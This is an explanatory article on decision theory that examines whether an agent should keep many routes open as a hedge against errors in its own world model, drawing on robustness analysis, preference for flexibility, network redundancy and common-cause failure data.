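# Keeping many routes open as a hedge against an agent's own model errors

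## What does it mean to hedge against one's own model errors?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose when it is uncertain about the results of its choices. Much of it concerns agents that plan by working out the probable results of each course of action and choosing the best. A plan can be no better than the description of the world it relies on. For example, if a hiker's map shows a bridge that a flood has washed away, a route planned over that bridge will fail at the river.

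To hedge is to accept a small, certain loss to protect against a larger, uncertain one. People usually hedge against events they can name, such as rain or a fall in prices. An agent that hedges against its own model errors accepts that loss because its model may be wrong, perhaps even where the model indicates no uncertainty. One old way to do this is to prefer positions that keep many routes open.

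### Planning with a world model

An agent's world model describes which states exist and what each action leads to. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, in as much detail as matters for the choice, such as being at the foot of a mountain pass with two days' food. The usual mathematical form for such a model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) defines an MDP as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, s′, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function R(s, s′, a) for the reward on that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

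A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A route is narrower because it gives only one sequence of actions and states from the present state to the goal. An agent that has only a route has no instructions if it leaves that route, whereas a policy still specifies an action, provided the model contains the agent's new state.

Planners also have to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. They commonly use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward n steps away by γⁿ. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. The sum of the weights, 1/(1 − γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead later rewards influence present choices, called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent with an effective horizon of ten steps places almost no value on a spare route that would only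 become useful sixty steps from now.

With these pieces the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, s′, a) × [R(s, s′, a) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. In words, the agent takes the best action available, counts the reward for the step, and adds the discounted value of wherever it ends up. Everything on the right-hand side comes out of the model. The agent maximises using the probabilities it has written down, and then the world moves it around according to the real ones. Any gap between the two is a model error, and because of it the value an agent collects can differ from the value it computed.

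### Three ways for a model to be wrong

The mildest model error is to list every possible outcome but assign the wrong probabilities. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 2013), a 1995 conference paper later put online, gives the example of a host who can hold a party outdoors, on the porch or indoors. Outdoors is worth $100 in sunshine and nothing in rain, the porch $90 and $20, and indoors $40 and $50. A host who puts the chance of sun at 0.8 should choose outdoors, for an expected $80 against $76 on the porch. If the true chance is below two-thirds, the porch is better than outdoors, and below 0.375 indoors is best. An error in the probability does harm only if it changes which option looks best. A host who believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 loses nothing, because outdoors is the best choice at both figures.

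A possibility missing from the model is harder to deal with, because no number in the model represents it. Chávez and Shachter illustrate the difference with two imaginary advisers. A clairvoyant can answer any unambiguous question of fact about a variable the agent has already defined, such as whether the next coin will land heads. They call this kind of uncertainty "Small World". A psychic can answer open-ended questions, such as whether anything strange will happen during the toss, and might reply that the agent's opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air. Uncertainty that only a psychic could settle is "Large World". The terms go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he explained them with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross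 until you come to them.

Chávez and Shachter illustrate the problem with a story about a planner who has to ferry missionaries across a river while cannibals wait on both banks. The planner weighs the chance of an ambush at each landing place and also allows for a snapped oar and a thunderstorm. In midstream the boat springs a leak, which the planner did not foresee, and the missionaries drown. The surprise could equally have been pleasant, such as the cannibals being away at a wedding. Chávez and Shachter conclude that no one can plan for every surprise, and that trying to do so is probably incoherent anyway. They recommend studying how plans perform under Small World uncertainty for clues about how the same plans would perform under the remaining uncertainty.

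That recommendation rests on the hope that plans which adapt well to the surprises on the list will also adapt well to surprises that are not on it. The river story gives this mixed support. A second boat would have saved the missionaries from a leak that nobody had foreseen. But a planner worried about ambushes would have arranged a second landing place, which would not have helped them.

Philosophers discuss missing possibilities under the name of limited awareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. Her decision model includes the states in which the moth eats the cactus and in which it does not, but omits a third in which the moth becomes a pest and eats native plants. She also never considers other options,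 such as a targeted chemical or a different insect. The example is based on an Australian episode of the 1920s in which the moth did clear the cactus, though other pest controls introduced in Australia ended badly.

Halpern and colleagues argue that the first of these two gaps, unknown states, causes no major problem for a learner that knows its actions. When an action leads somewhere new, the learner adds the place to its model. Unknown actions are worse, because an agent cannot try what it has not thought of. The researchers therefore add an "explore" action, which may or may not reveal a new option, and show that what the agent can learn depends on how likely this action is to succeed. If that probability is too low, the agent can never learn to act near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can learn but may need exponentially long, and above that the time becomes manageable.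 A travelling agent's model may include a road that does not exist or lack one that does. The result about unknown states also assumes that the learner survives its discoveries and can try again, which the party in the boat could not do.

A model can also become wrong because the world changes. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for simulating changing worlds, uses the example of an agent crossing a frozen lake. The agent moves in its intended direction with some probability, which changes when the lake becomes more slippery. The agent may learn that something has changed but not by how much. It may know the new probability exactly but have no time to train a new policy. Or it may not know that anything has changed and keep planning for the old lake. At any one moment, this looks like an ordinary wrong probability, but here the agent's past experience supports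 the outdated figure, and the more of that experience it has stored, the more confident it will be in that figure.

Change can also be for the better. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) sorts sudden changes by how they affect the length of the best solutions. A "barrier" makes them longer, as when a door that took one key now takes two. A "shortcut" makes them shorter, and a "delta" leaves their length the same. People who recommend keeping other roads open have barriers in mind, such as a closed road.

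That classification holds the agent's mission fixed, so it covers doubt about how the world works but not doubt about what the agent wants. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction, listing changes in how actions lead to outcomes separately from changes in rewards or goals. Suppose one traveller knows she wants to reach the coast but is unsure which roads are passable, while another has a perfect map but can't yet tell whether she will prefer the coast or the mountains tomorrow. Both have some reason to stop at a crossroads, but only the first is hedging against errors in her model of the world. Treating the two kinds of doubt as the same would prejudge questions such as whether keeping routes open is the same as seeking power.

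An agent can also fail with an accurate map if it loses track of its position. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but forced detours made their routes break down, and a street map reconstructed from their output contained streets with impossible orientations. The researchers concluded that the networks had not recovered the true map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of one of these networks, the one trained on random walks, and found a highly faithful map. The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's position. On long and unusual journeys, its internal signal for the current intersection grew weak, signals for other intersections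 interfered, and it produced turns that were legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal substantially restored its performance. An agent with this problem gains little from a junction with many exits, because it will misjudge which exits are in front of it.

### Robust plans and adaptive plans

A plan can withstand model error by being robust or adaptive. A robust plan does acceptably under many models without anyone changing it. An adaptive plan does well because the agent can observe what has happened and then switch. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (Shachter and Mandelbaum, 2013), a paper from 1996, illustrates the distinction with an investment portfolio. Money locked away for a long term is inflexible. A robust investment performs well in a variety of market conditions, so its owner can leave it alone. An adaptive investment can be shifted easily as markets move, but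 it may do badly if its owner doesn't follow the news.

In an adaptive plan, the agent always commits first, then observes, then reacts. Without the observation, the extra reactions are useless.

In Chávez and Shachter's party example, the porch can be either a final choice or a starting point that leaves room to move. As a final choice, it falls $7.29 short of the best option when averaged over every possible chance of sunshine from 0 to 1, compared with more than $12 for outdoors and about $17 for indoors. The porch is robust because it is never a disastrous choice, though it is seldom the best one. In a second version, the host may start on the porch, hear a forecast that is right nine times in ten, and move the party, at a total cost of $6. With a 0.7 chance of sun, this plan is worth about $73, against $70 for committing to an outdoor party. The gain comes from moving, and it would disappear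 if the forecast were poor or moving cost too much.

Shachter and Mandelbaum propose a way to guess how much uncertainty a model leaves out. They take the spread of outcomes that the model predicts, stretch it by a factor k, and call one plan more flexible than another if a risk-averse decision-maker prefers it at every k above some level. They admit that the assumptions behind this are hard to justify. The most doubtful is that the uncertainty in the model shows where the missing uncertainty lies. If a model includes the risk of an ambush but not of a leak in the boat, stretching its predictions will not account for the leak. Still, an agent that wants to weigh a hedge's benefit against its drawbacks seems to need some guess of this kind, because otherwise it cannot estimate the benefit.

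### The pass and the junction

In an invented example, a traveller wants to reach a goal worth 100 points and must commit to one of two ways there. Going by the pass subtracts 10 points, and a single route leads from the pass to the goal. Going by the junction subtracts 15 points, and three routes lead from there to the goal. On arriving at the junction, the traveller sees which of the three are open and takes one of those. If no route is open from the chosen place, the traveller doesn't reach the goal and still loses the points for getting that far. The example ignores discounting.

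The traveller's map shows all four routes as open. Let e, the closure rate, be the probability that a route the traveller counts on turns out to be unusable. It covers every kind of model error, including a wrong estimate of avalanche risk, a landslide the mapmaker never considered, and a road the authorities closed after the map was printed. Suppose also that the routes close independently, so that learning one is closed doesn't change the probability that the others are.

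The route from the pass is open with probability 1 − e, which makes the pass worth

100(1 − e) − 10 = 90 − 100e.

The junction fails only when all three of its routes are closed, and the probability of that is e × e × e. It is therefore worth

100(1 − e³) − 15 = 85 − 100e³.

With a perfect model, e = 0, and the pass is better than the junction by 90 to 85. A traveller who trusts the map completely will always choose the pass, whatever the true closure rate is. A traveller who hedges by choosing the junction gives up that difference of 5, whether or not any road is closed. Going to the junction is an adaptive plan in the sense above, because its advantage depends on the traveller looking at the roads before choosing one.

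The argument for keeping routes open then rests on the claim that the junction's advantage over the pass grows as the model becomes more likely to be wrong. In this example, that advantage, 100(e − e³) − 5, grows only until e reaches about 0.58. It then shrinks, because three roads are little better than one when nearly every road is closed.

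## Does ordinary expected-utility reasoning already count the value of open routes?

In 1939 the economist George Stigler compared two factories designed for the same expected output. One is cheaper at that output, but its costs climb steeply if demand rises or falls. The other is slightly more expensive at that output, but its costs stay tolerable over a wide range. According to Chávez and Shachter, Stigler measured flexibility by the curvature of the cost curve, so a flatter curve means a more flexible factory.

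Suppose, with invented figures, that both factories expect to make 10 units. The steep one costs 100 plus four times the square of any departure from 10, and the flat one costs 110 plus the square of the departure. If demand is one unit off, the steep factory costs 104 and the flat one 111. If it is three units off, they cost 136 and 119. The better choice depends on how far demand is likely to stray, so, as Shachter and Mandelbaum point out, a manager needs a probability distribution over output as well as the cost curves. With that distribution, the manager can choose the factory with the lower expected cost. This is expected-utility reasoning, the standard rule of decision theory, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. A separate preference for flexibility may add nothing to it.

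### Counting the plans that remain

Operational researchers, who apply mathematics to management problems, proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered companies that expand in stages over many years. The scheme that looks best at the start may be a poor one by the time the later stages arrive, and the company can't undo the early stages. They recommended a first step that keeps as many "good" schemes open as possible, and illustrated the idea with the choice of sites for new factories. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972), in *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions*, took the proposal further. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the definition as a ratio:

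robustness of first step i = n(Sᵢ) / n(S).

Here S is the set of all end plans with acceptable performance, Sᵢ is the subset still reachable after step i, and n( ) is the number of plans in a set.

Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, describe a company that can launch a product, enter a new market or buy another firm. Two more rounds of choices follow, leading to eleven possible end states. In a sustained global boom, six of these are desirable. Launching the product keeps two of the six within reach, so it scores 2/6. Entering the market keeps five within reach and scores 5/6, but it also rules out one end state that could be highly desirable whatever happens. Dyson and Oliveira note that Rosenhead meant such scores to start a discussion, not to be followed slavishly.

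In the example of the pass and the junction, each of the four routes is an end plan. Suppose a route is acceptable if it leaves the traveller with at least 80 points when open. The route from the pass leaves 90 and each route from the junction leaves 85, so all four qualify. The pass scores 1/4 and the junction 3/4. If the traveller raises the threshold to 88 points, only the route from the pass qualifies, and the scores become 1 for the pass and 0 for the junction, even though the roads haven't changed. The ratio also leaves out the closure rate, so the scores don't depend on how accurate the map is.

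The ratio is exactly right if the agent believes that precisely one acceptable plan will turn out to be workable and that each is equally likely to be that one. It is then the probability that the agent can still reach the workable plan. A traveller who has heard that three of the four roads are closed, but not which three, has a 3/4 chance of reaching the open road from the junction and a 1/4 chance from the pass. If each road instead has an independent 10% chance of being closed, the chances of reaching an open road are 99.9% and 90%. A traveller who relies on the ratio in that case ranks the two places correctly but greatly overestimates the difference between them.

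Supporters of the rule intended it for situations where nobody can supply the probabilities. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, made that case in an early 1980s working paper on planning in developing countries. The probabilities of the outcomes a planner can list add up to less than one, because some probability belongs to events nobody has listed, and this remainder grows as the plan reaches further ahead. Since no one can estimate the remainder reliably, the paper recommends keeping the largest number of desirable options open. From that number it subtracts the good plans that other countries' reactions to a policy would close off. The argument gives planners a reason to want flexibility, but it doesn't show that they should measure flexibility by counting options.

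### What a complete model already includes

*Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, an early comment in *Operational Research Quarterly*, rewrote the robustness proposal in the usual format for decisions under uncertainty. It listed possible future environments and sequences of decisions, with a measure of how well each sequence performs in each environment. A planner who can fill in such a table and add probabilities seems not to need a separate count of open routes. If a first step leads to good continuations in many environments, its expected value will already be higher for that reason. Shachter and Mandelbaum describe a school of thought that holds this view.

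Finance also counts the value of flexibility, measuring it in money like everything else in a project. A "real option" is the right, but not the duty, to do something later with a project, such as expand or abandon it. Dyson and Oliveira explain that a project's full value is its value with the plan held fixed plus the value of these options. If a factory is worth V now and would be worth Vₑ after an expansion costing Iₑ, then when the owner decides, the option to expand is worth Vₑ − V − Iₑ, or zero if that is negative, since the owner can decline.

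Chávez and Shachter turned the objection into a theorem. They define the brittleness of an action as the amount by which it is expected to fall short of whatever would have been best in hindsight. If v(d, X) is the value of action d when the uncertain facts turn out to be X, then

brittleness of dᵢ = E[max over d of v(d, X) − v(dᵢ, X)],

where E means the average weighted by probability. Their Theorem 1 states that the action with the highest expected utility is also the least brittle. For the proof, split the average into two parts:

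E[max over d of v(d, X)] − E[v(dᵢ, X)].

The first part is the same for every action, so brittleness is smallest when the second part, the action's expected utility, is largest.

For the traveller with a closure rate of 10%, the best choice in hindsight is worth 89.5 points on average. The pass has an expected value of 80 and the junction 84.9, so their brittleness is 9.5 and 4.6. The junction wins by 4.9 points on either measure, as it must. But a traveller who trusts the map completely assumes a closure rate of zero and calculates a brittleness of 0 for the pass and 5 for the junction. The theorem still holds, but the traveller can't use it to detect errors in the map, because both sides of the comparison use the map's probabilities.

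### Doubting the probabilities

Chávez and Shachter accept that expected utility accounts for variation in outcomes, but they argue that an agent should also worry about variation in its beliefs. For the party host who puts the chance of sun at 0.8, brittleness under their first definition is $10 for the outdoor party and $14 for the porch, so outdoors is the least brittle choice, as the theorem requires. Their second definition averages the shortfall equally over every possible chance of sun, and the porch did best on that measure. They conclude that the most flexible option need not be the one with the highest expected utility.

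This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the proof of Theorem 1 also works for the second definition. The shortfall is again a fixed number minus the option's expected value. The only change is that the host now averages over all chances of sun equally, which amounts to replacing a probability of 0.8 with 0.5. At even odds the porch is worth $55, outdoors $50 and indoors $45, so a host who believed sun and rain were equally likely would choose the porch by ordinary expected-utility reasoning.

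Chávez and Shachter defend the equal weights as a natural baseline that reflects maximum uncertainty about what the host might still learn. But the host presumably had some reason for saying 0.8, such as the time of year, and equal weights ignore it. A host with moderate doubts could mix the two beliefs instead. If there is a 50% chance that the figure of 0.8 is sound, and otherwise sun and rain are equally likely, the overall chance of sun is 0.65. The porch is then worth $65.50 and outdoors $65, so doubt about the model has changed the decision. Expected utility could account for that doubt because the host put a number on it.

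### Stretching the model's uncertainty

Shachter and Mandelbaum put their number in a different place, in the factor k by which they stretch a model's predicted outcomes. They compare the stretched plans by their certain equivalents. A certain equivalent is the sure sum that the decision-maker would accept in exchange for an uncertain one, and for a risk-averse person it is lower than the average outcome. If her aversion to risk, r, is the same at every level of wealth, stretching the outcomes by k ranks the plans just as multiplying r by k would. When outcomes follow a normal distribution, the ranking depends on

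mean − k × r × variance / 2.

Suppose that Stigler's steep factory has an average profit of 100 with a variance of 400, the flat one has an average of 90 with a variance of 100, and r is 0.02. The steep factory then scores 100 − 4k and the flat one 90 − k. If the model's variances are correct (k = 1), the steep factory wins by 96 to 89. If k is above 3⅓, the flat one scores higher. The manager can therefore ask whether the true variances could be more than 3⅓ times what the model predicts.

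The method assumes that the uncertainty in the model shows where the missing uncertainty lies, which is doubtful. It also assumes that adding uncertainty to the model can make up for what the modeller left out, and that the model still produces sensible results outside the range it was built for. Shachter and Mandelbaum suggest that the measure may be most useful as a prompt for thinking up better plans.

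The choice between the pass and the junction shows how much these assumptions matter. On a map with no closures, both outcomes are certain, so there is no spread to stretch and the pass stays ahead at every value of k, however doubtful the map. If the traveller assumes a closure rate of 10%, moderate stretching strongly favours the junction. Extreme stretching puts the pass ahead again, because the certain equivalent falls towards the worst possible outcome, which is −10 points for the pass and −15 for the junction. With r at 0.01 per point, this reversal happens when k is about 92. Shachter and Mandelbaum's definition of flexibility depends on what happens at very high k, so it counts the pass as more flexible, even though no one would stretch a model that far in practice. To get a sensible answer, a planner has to choose a plausible range for k, which requires first guessing how wrong the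 model is.

### Preferring a longer menu

Economists have asked what a preference for flexibility reveals about the person who has it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options, where the person later picks one option from the chosen set. Ahn and Sarver give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak. If she knew, a restaurant serving both would be no better for her than one serving only the dish she wanted. So if she strictly prefers the restaurant with both to a restaurant serving only salad and to one serving only steak, she must be uncertain.

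Kreps assumed that a set is always at least as good as any of its parts. He showed that under mild conditions such a person acts as if there were several hidden states s, and as if the value of a menu x were

V(x) = Σ over s of (max over b in x of U(b, s)),

where U(b, s) is the value of option b in state s. In words, she takes the best item on the menu in each state and adds up the results. Suppose steak is worth 10 and salad 2 in one state, and steak is worth 3 and salad 8 in the other. A steak restaurant is then worth 13, a salad bar 10, and a restaurant serving both 18.

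The hidden states in this version are future tastes, so it covers doubt about what the agent will want, not about the world. Kreps widened the interpretation in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992). As Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998), someone who believes her list of possible events is complete can decide today what she would do in each, but someone who suspects the list is incomplete will be reluctant to commit herself, even to a plan that covers every event she can foresee. Her reluctance shows that she expects surprises, although she can't name them.

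An unforeseen event in this sense is one the agent has never thought of, not one to which it has assigned zero probability. Dekel and colleagues offer a test: being told that an event "might or might not happen" may change the decision of someone who never thought of it, but gives no information to someone who considered it and ruled it out. They also point out that unforeseen events often do no harm. Hardly anyone choosing a route to work thinks about ambulances or roadworks, but this doesn't matter as long as the commuter has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Likewise, if the traveller knows that one road in ten fails, it makes no difference whether the cause will be a landslide or a locked gate. But the commuter's estimate comes from hundreds of earlier journeys, and a traveller in new country has nothing comparable.

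An agent's choices between menus can fit more than one set of hidden states. Take an agent that cares only about how many items a menu has. Its choices fit three states, in each of which a different item is worth 1 and the others nothing, much like the belief that made Rosenhead's ratio correct. They fit equally well with states in which the agent ranks the items first, second and third. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved the problem by letting menus include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two dishes. Adding a particular coin toss to a menu gains nothing with the first set of states, but with the second the toss is sometimes the best option, so the agent's choices now differ. The three economists proved that if the agent's later preferences all obey expected-utility theory, essentially only one set of hidden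 states fits, and the size of that set measures the agent's uncertainty about the future. They also dropped the assumption that extra options never hurt. For example, a person who expects to be tempted by an unhealthy snack may prefer a menu without it.

These results answer part of the objection that expected utility can't handle what the agent has not foreseen. An agent can value flexibility as protection against events it can't name and still behave like an expected-utility maximiser, by considering how well or badly things might go instead of what might cause it. But the theorems assume that the agent already prefers flexibility. They don't establish how strong that preference should be, and Kreps's version doesn't yield meaningful probabilities for the hidden states, so no one could calculate a closure rate from it.

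They also describe agents that know their own limits. Kochov (2018) explicitly assumes this in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, and uses choices made over time to distinguish unforeseen events from events whose likelihood is merely unclear. Ahn and Sarver use an agent's choice of menu and its later choices from that menu to identify when it must have completely overlooked a state that then occurred. Such an agent places no value on keeping a route open for that state, because it sees no use for the route until the state occurs.

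### What a count of options leaves out

In Kreps's formula, an extra option adds value only if it beats everything else on the menu in some state. A plain count doesn't apply this test, so it can count duplicates. Suppose a surveyor redraws one of the three roads from the junction as two lanes that cross the same bridge. The junction's robustness score rises from 3/4 to 4/5, but the traveller's chance of getting through barely changes. Kreps's test would remove the duplicate, but the traveller would first have to specify the states in which each road is best, and the count was attractive because it avoided that work.

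Counting routes also gives one that barely qualifies the same weight as an excellent one. Adding up their values instead doesn't fix this, because the agent will use only one route. Ten routes worth 20 points each would outscore a single reliable route worth 100. Wong and Rosenhead (2000), in *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*, later revised the definition of the score, but any score built on a list of end plans is limited by what is on the list.

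This last problem is the most serious for a hedge against model error. Rosenhead (1978), in *An Education in Robustness*, used the method to help a 14-year-old girl choose her examination subjects, judging each combination by the desirable careers it would leave open. That is a sensible way to advise a teenager, but it counted only careers that somebody could list in the 1970s. A subject earned no credit for preparing her for an occupation nobody had thought of yet.

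## How much protection do extra routes give when some turn out to be closed?

In the example of the pass and the junction, each route is open or closed as a whole. Most real routes are chains of links, such as stretches of road, and one broken link closes the route. If a route has L links that each work with probability p and fail independently, the route is open with probability p^L. A traveller who is 95% sure of each stretch of a ten-stretch road should therefore be only about 60% sure of reaching the end. The route's closure rate e is 1 − p^L, or about 0.40 in this case.

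If the traveller can choose among n such routes, and no two of them share a link, the probability that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − p^L)^n.

The term in brackets is the closure rate e, so with three routes the formula gives the 1 − e³ used to calculate the junction's value. A second ten-link route raises the traveller's chances from 60% to 84%, a third to 94% and a fourth to 97%. Each added route helps less than the one before because it matters only when all the others are closed.

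A few extra routes can't make up for the added risk of a much longer journey. If each route has fifty links instead of ten, a single route is open only 8% of the time, and at least one of three is open 21% of the time. The traveller would need about 35 separate routes to get back to a 94% chance of finding one open.

### Choosing again at every stage

Now suppose that the three ten-link roads run side by side and meet at the end of every stretch, so that the traveller can change roads there. A stage stops the traveller only if all three of its parallel links are closed, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The probability of getting through all ten stages is

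(1 − 0.05³)^10 ≈ 0.999.

Both layouts use thirty links. The traveller fails about once in 15 journeys with separate roads and about once in 800 with meeting points. It would take eight separate roads to match the layout with meeting points. Over fifty stages, the traveller still gets through 99.4% of the time on roads with meeting points.

Separate roads do worse than roads with meeting points because a single closure blocks a whole road. If the northern road is closed at its second stretch, the middle road at its fifth and the southern road at its ninth, the traveller can't get through. With meeting points, the traveller could go round each closure by switching roads. Meeting points never reduce the chance of getting through, because the traveller can ignore them.

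Giving each component its own spare is generally more reliable than adding a duplicate of the whole system, as Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu (2026) write in *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level*. Reliability engineers call this the Barlow–Proschan principle. *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System* (2017) proves a version for systems that work as long as k of their n parts do. A route is the case where k equals n, because every part has to work. When one working part is enough, the two arrangements are equally reliable.

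The number of exits from an agent's present state matters less than whether later states also have several exits. If the routes split once and never reconnect, the agent can choose only once, before it has seen most of the route it picks.

If reaching the goal is worth 100 points, meeting points add about 6.3 points in the ten-stage example, so they aren't worth including if their downsides amount to much more than 0.6 points per stage. They are also useless to a traveller who doesn't notice a closure in time to change roads.

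### Bottlenecks

A count of routes is most misleading when all the routes share a link. Suppose three roads lead to a river, a single bridge crosses it, and four roads lead from the far bank to the goal. That makes twelve routes, all of which close if the bridge does. If each road and the bridge have an independent 10% chance of being closed, the traveller gets through with probability 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.9999, or about 0.90. Two routes of three links each, with no shared links, would give about 0.93.

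A better count is the largest number of routes of which no two share a link. Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, states that this number equals the size of the minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose closure separates the start from the goal. If there are k such routes, closing fewer than k links leaves at least one of them open. It is harder to prove that if k is the largest possible number of such routes, closing some set of k links blocks every route to the goal.

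So the narrowest bottleneck determines how many closures a traveller is certain to survive. With a minimum cut of three, a way through remains after any two closures, but some set of three blocks every route. The twelve routes over the bridge have a minimum cut of one. In the running example, the minimum cut is three from the junction and one from the pass. Redrawing one of the junction's roads as two lanes over the same bridge raised the junction's robustness score earlier, but it leaves the minimum cut at three. If only one road leads from the traveller's home to the junction, however, the minimum cut for the whole journey is one. The example avoids this by assuming that the traveller always reaches the junction.

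A planner who prepares for the worst case needs to know only the size of the minimum cut. When closures are random, the number of small cuts matters as well. The two layouts of thirty links both have a minimum cut of three. On the separate roads, any choice of one link from each road is a cut, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cuts of three links. The layout with meeting points has only ten, one for each stage. This is why the separate roads fail so much more often, although both layouts can survive any two closures.

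Computers can find minimum cuts quickly, even in large networks, but the planner can only calculate them from the map. Three roads that are separate on the map may cross the same river on three bridges that one flood could carry away.

### When one cause closes several routes

The value of 84.9 points for the junction at a closure rate of 0.1 assumed that its three roads close independently. More generally, the junction is worth

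85 − 100 × (probability that all three roads are closed),

while the pass stays at 80. The junction is therefore better only if the probability of losing all three roads at once is below 0.05.

Suppose that one cause, such as heavy snow, closes all three roads with probability 0.05, and that each road's total probability of closure is still 0.1. In the 95% of cases without heavy snow, each road must be closed with probability 0.0526, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.1. The probability that all three are closed is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³, or about 0.0501. The junction falls to just under 80 points and loses its advantage over the pass, although each road is as reliable as before.

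Extra roads don't help if the same snow closes all of them. In the table, each road's total closure rate stays at 0.1 while the probability of the shared cause varies.

| Probability that one cause closes every road from the junction | Junction with three roads | Junction with ten roads | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 80 |
| 0.025 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80 |
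| 0.1 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80 |

Nuclear engineers have collected data on this kind of shared failure, because safety systems in power stations rely on spare pumps, valves and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) warns that shared failures can defeat this redundancy. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, estimated how common they are in American plants. In groups of two components, about 2% of failure events disabled both through a shared cause. In groups of three, about 0.5% disabled all three. These figures come from data for 1997 to 2015 and are about half of those for 1991 to 2005. The screens that filter incoming water had the highest share, about 6% in groups of three, because extreme conditions can plug them all at once.

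These rates are far below the one that made the junction a poor choice, at which roughly a quarter of closure events closed all three roads. If the traveller's roads failed together only as often as typical plant equipment does, the junction would still be worth about 84.7 points, and at the higher rate for the water screens it would be worth about 83. Shared failure at the measured rates therefore weakens the case for the junction but does not overturn it.

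They may be too favourable, because engineers have worked for decades to keep this equipment from failing together. Ma and Kvarfordt's database contains 405 shared failures between 1997 and 2020, and the yearly number fell from about 33 to about 3 over that period. Of the 405, 69 were complete failures of a whole group. The environment, human error and design were the leading causes of these complete failures, in similar numbers. Analysts most often identified better maintenance, closer monitoring and diversity as defences against them. Diversity includes buying equipment from different manufacturers. For a traveller, it would mean preferring roads that cross different valleys.

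Shared causes are also easy to overlook. After one component fails, plant operators often try to show that the failure was isolated by testing the spare or pointing to small differences between the parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept a successful test as evidence that the risk of shared failure is lower. It argues that such efforts often miss the real fault, which may lie, for example, in the maintenance programme shared by all the equipment.

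When an agent plans with a world model, all its routes come from that model, so they share a possible cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the map is perfect and a 50% chance that it was drawn carelessly, in which case each road is closed with probability 0.2. The average closure rate is 0.1, as before. All three roads are closed with probability 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004, so the junction is worth 84.6. If there is instead a 10% chance that the map is of the wrong valley and none of its roads exist, the average closure rate is still 0.1, but the junction is worth only 75.

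In both cases the pass is worth 80, because its value depends only on the average closure rate. The junction's value depends on the average of the cubed closure rate, which rises when the errors are concentrated in a few very bad maps. Spare routes therefore protect well against a map with scattered mistakes but poorly against one that is wrong throughout.

### When a whole network falls apart

These formulas suit simple layouts, but a city has an enormous number of routes between any two addresses, and they share links in complicated ways. Percolation theory addresses a simpler question about such networks. If each link is open independently with probability p, how large must p be for a connected region to extend across the whole network?

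On a very large square grid of two-way streets, the threshold is exactly 1/2. Newman, Grassberger and Ziff (2026), in *Strongly-connected percolation on directed lattices*, attribute this to duality, a kind of symmetry. Either an open path crosses the grid from left to right, or a cut, an unbroken line of closed streets from top to bottom, blocks every such path. The possible cuts on a square grid form another square grid, so crossing paths and cuts are equally likely when half of the streets are closed. On a large enough grid, a small change in the share of closed streets from that point makes one of them almost certain. A rise in closures from 10% to 40% therefore forces a traveller to take longer detours, but a rise from 45% to 55% almost certainly leaves no route across.

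Many networks have no grid layout. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), derived a condition for networks whose nodes, or connection points, have random links to each other. If k is the number of links at a node and ⟨ ⟩ stands for an average over all nodes, a large connected region is on the point of breaking up when

⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ = 2.

The left-hand side is the average number of links at a node reached by following a link. It is higher than the plain average ⟨k⟩ because well-connected nodes lie at the end of more links. One link is used to arrive, so a value of 2 leaves on average one way onward. Below 2, paths tend to reach dead ends. As in the ten-stage journey, long-range travel depends on having a way onward at each place along the route.

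If κ is the value of that ratio before any damage, the network breaks up once random failures have removed a fraction 1 − 1/(κ − 1) of its nodes. *Network resilience* (2020) gives this fraction as 1 − 1/⟨k⟩ for the simplest random network, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With an average of four links per node (⟨k⟩ = 4), the network can lose 75% of its nodes before the large region disappears.

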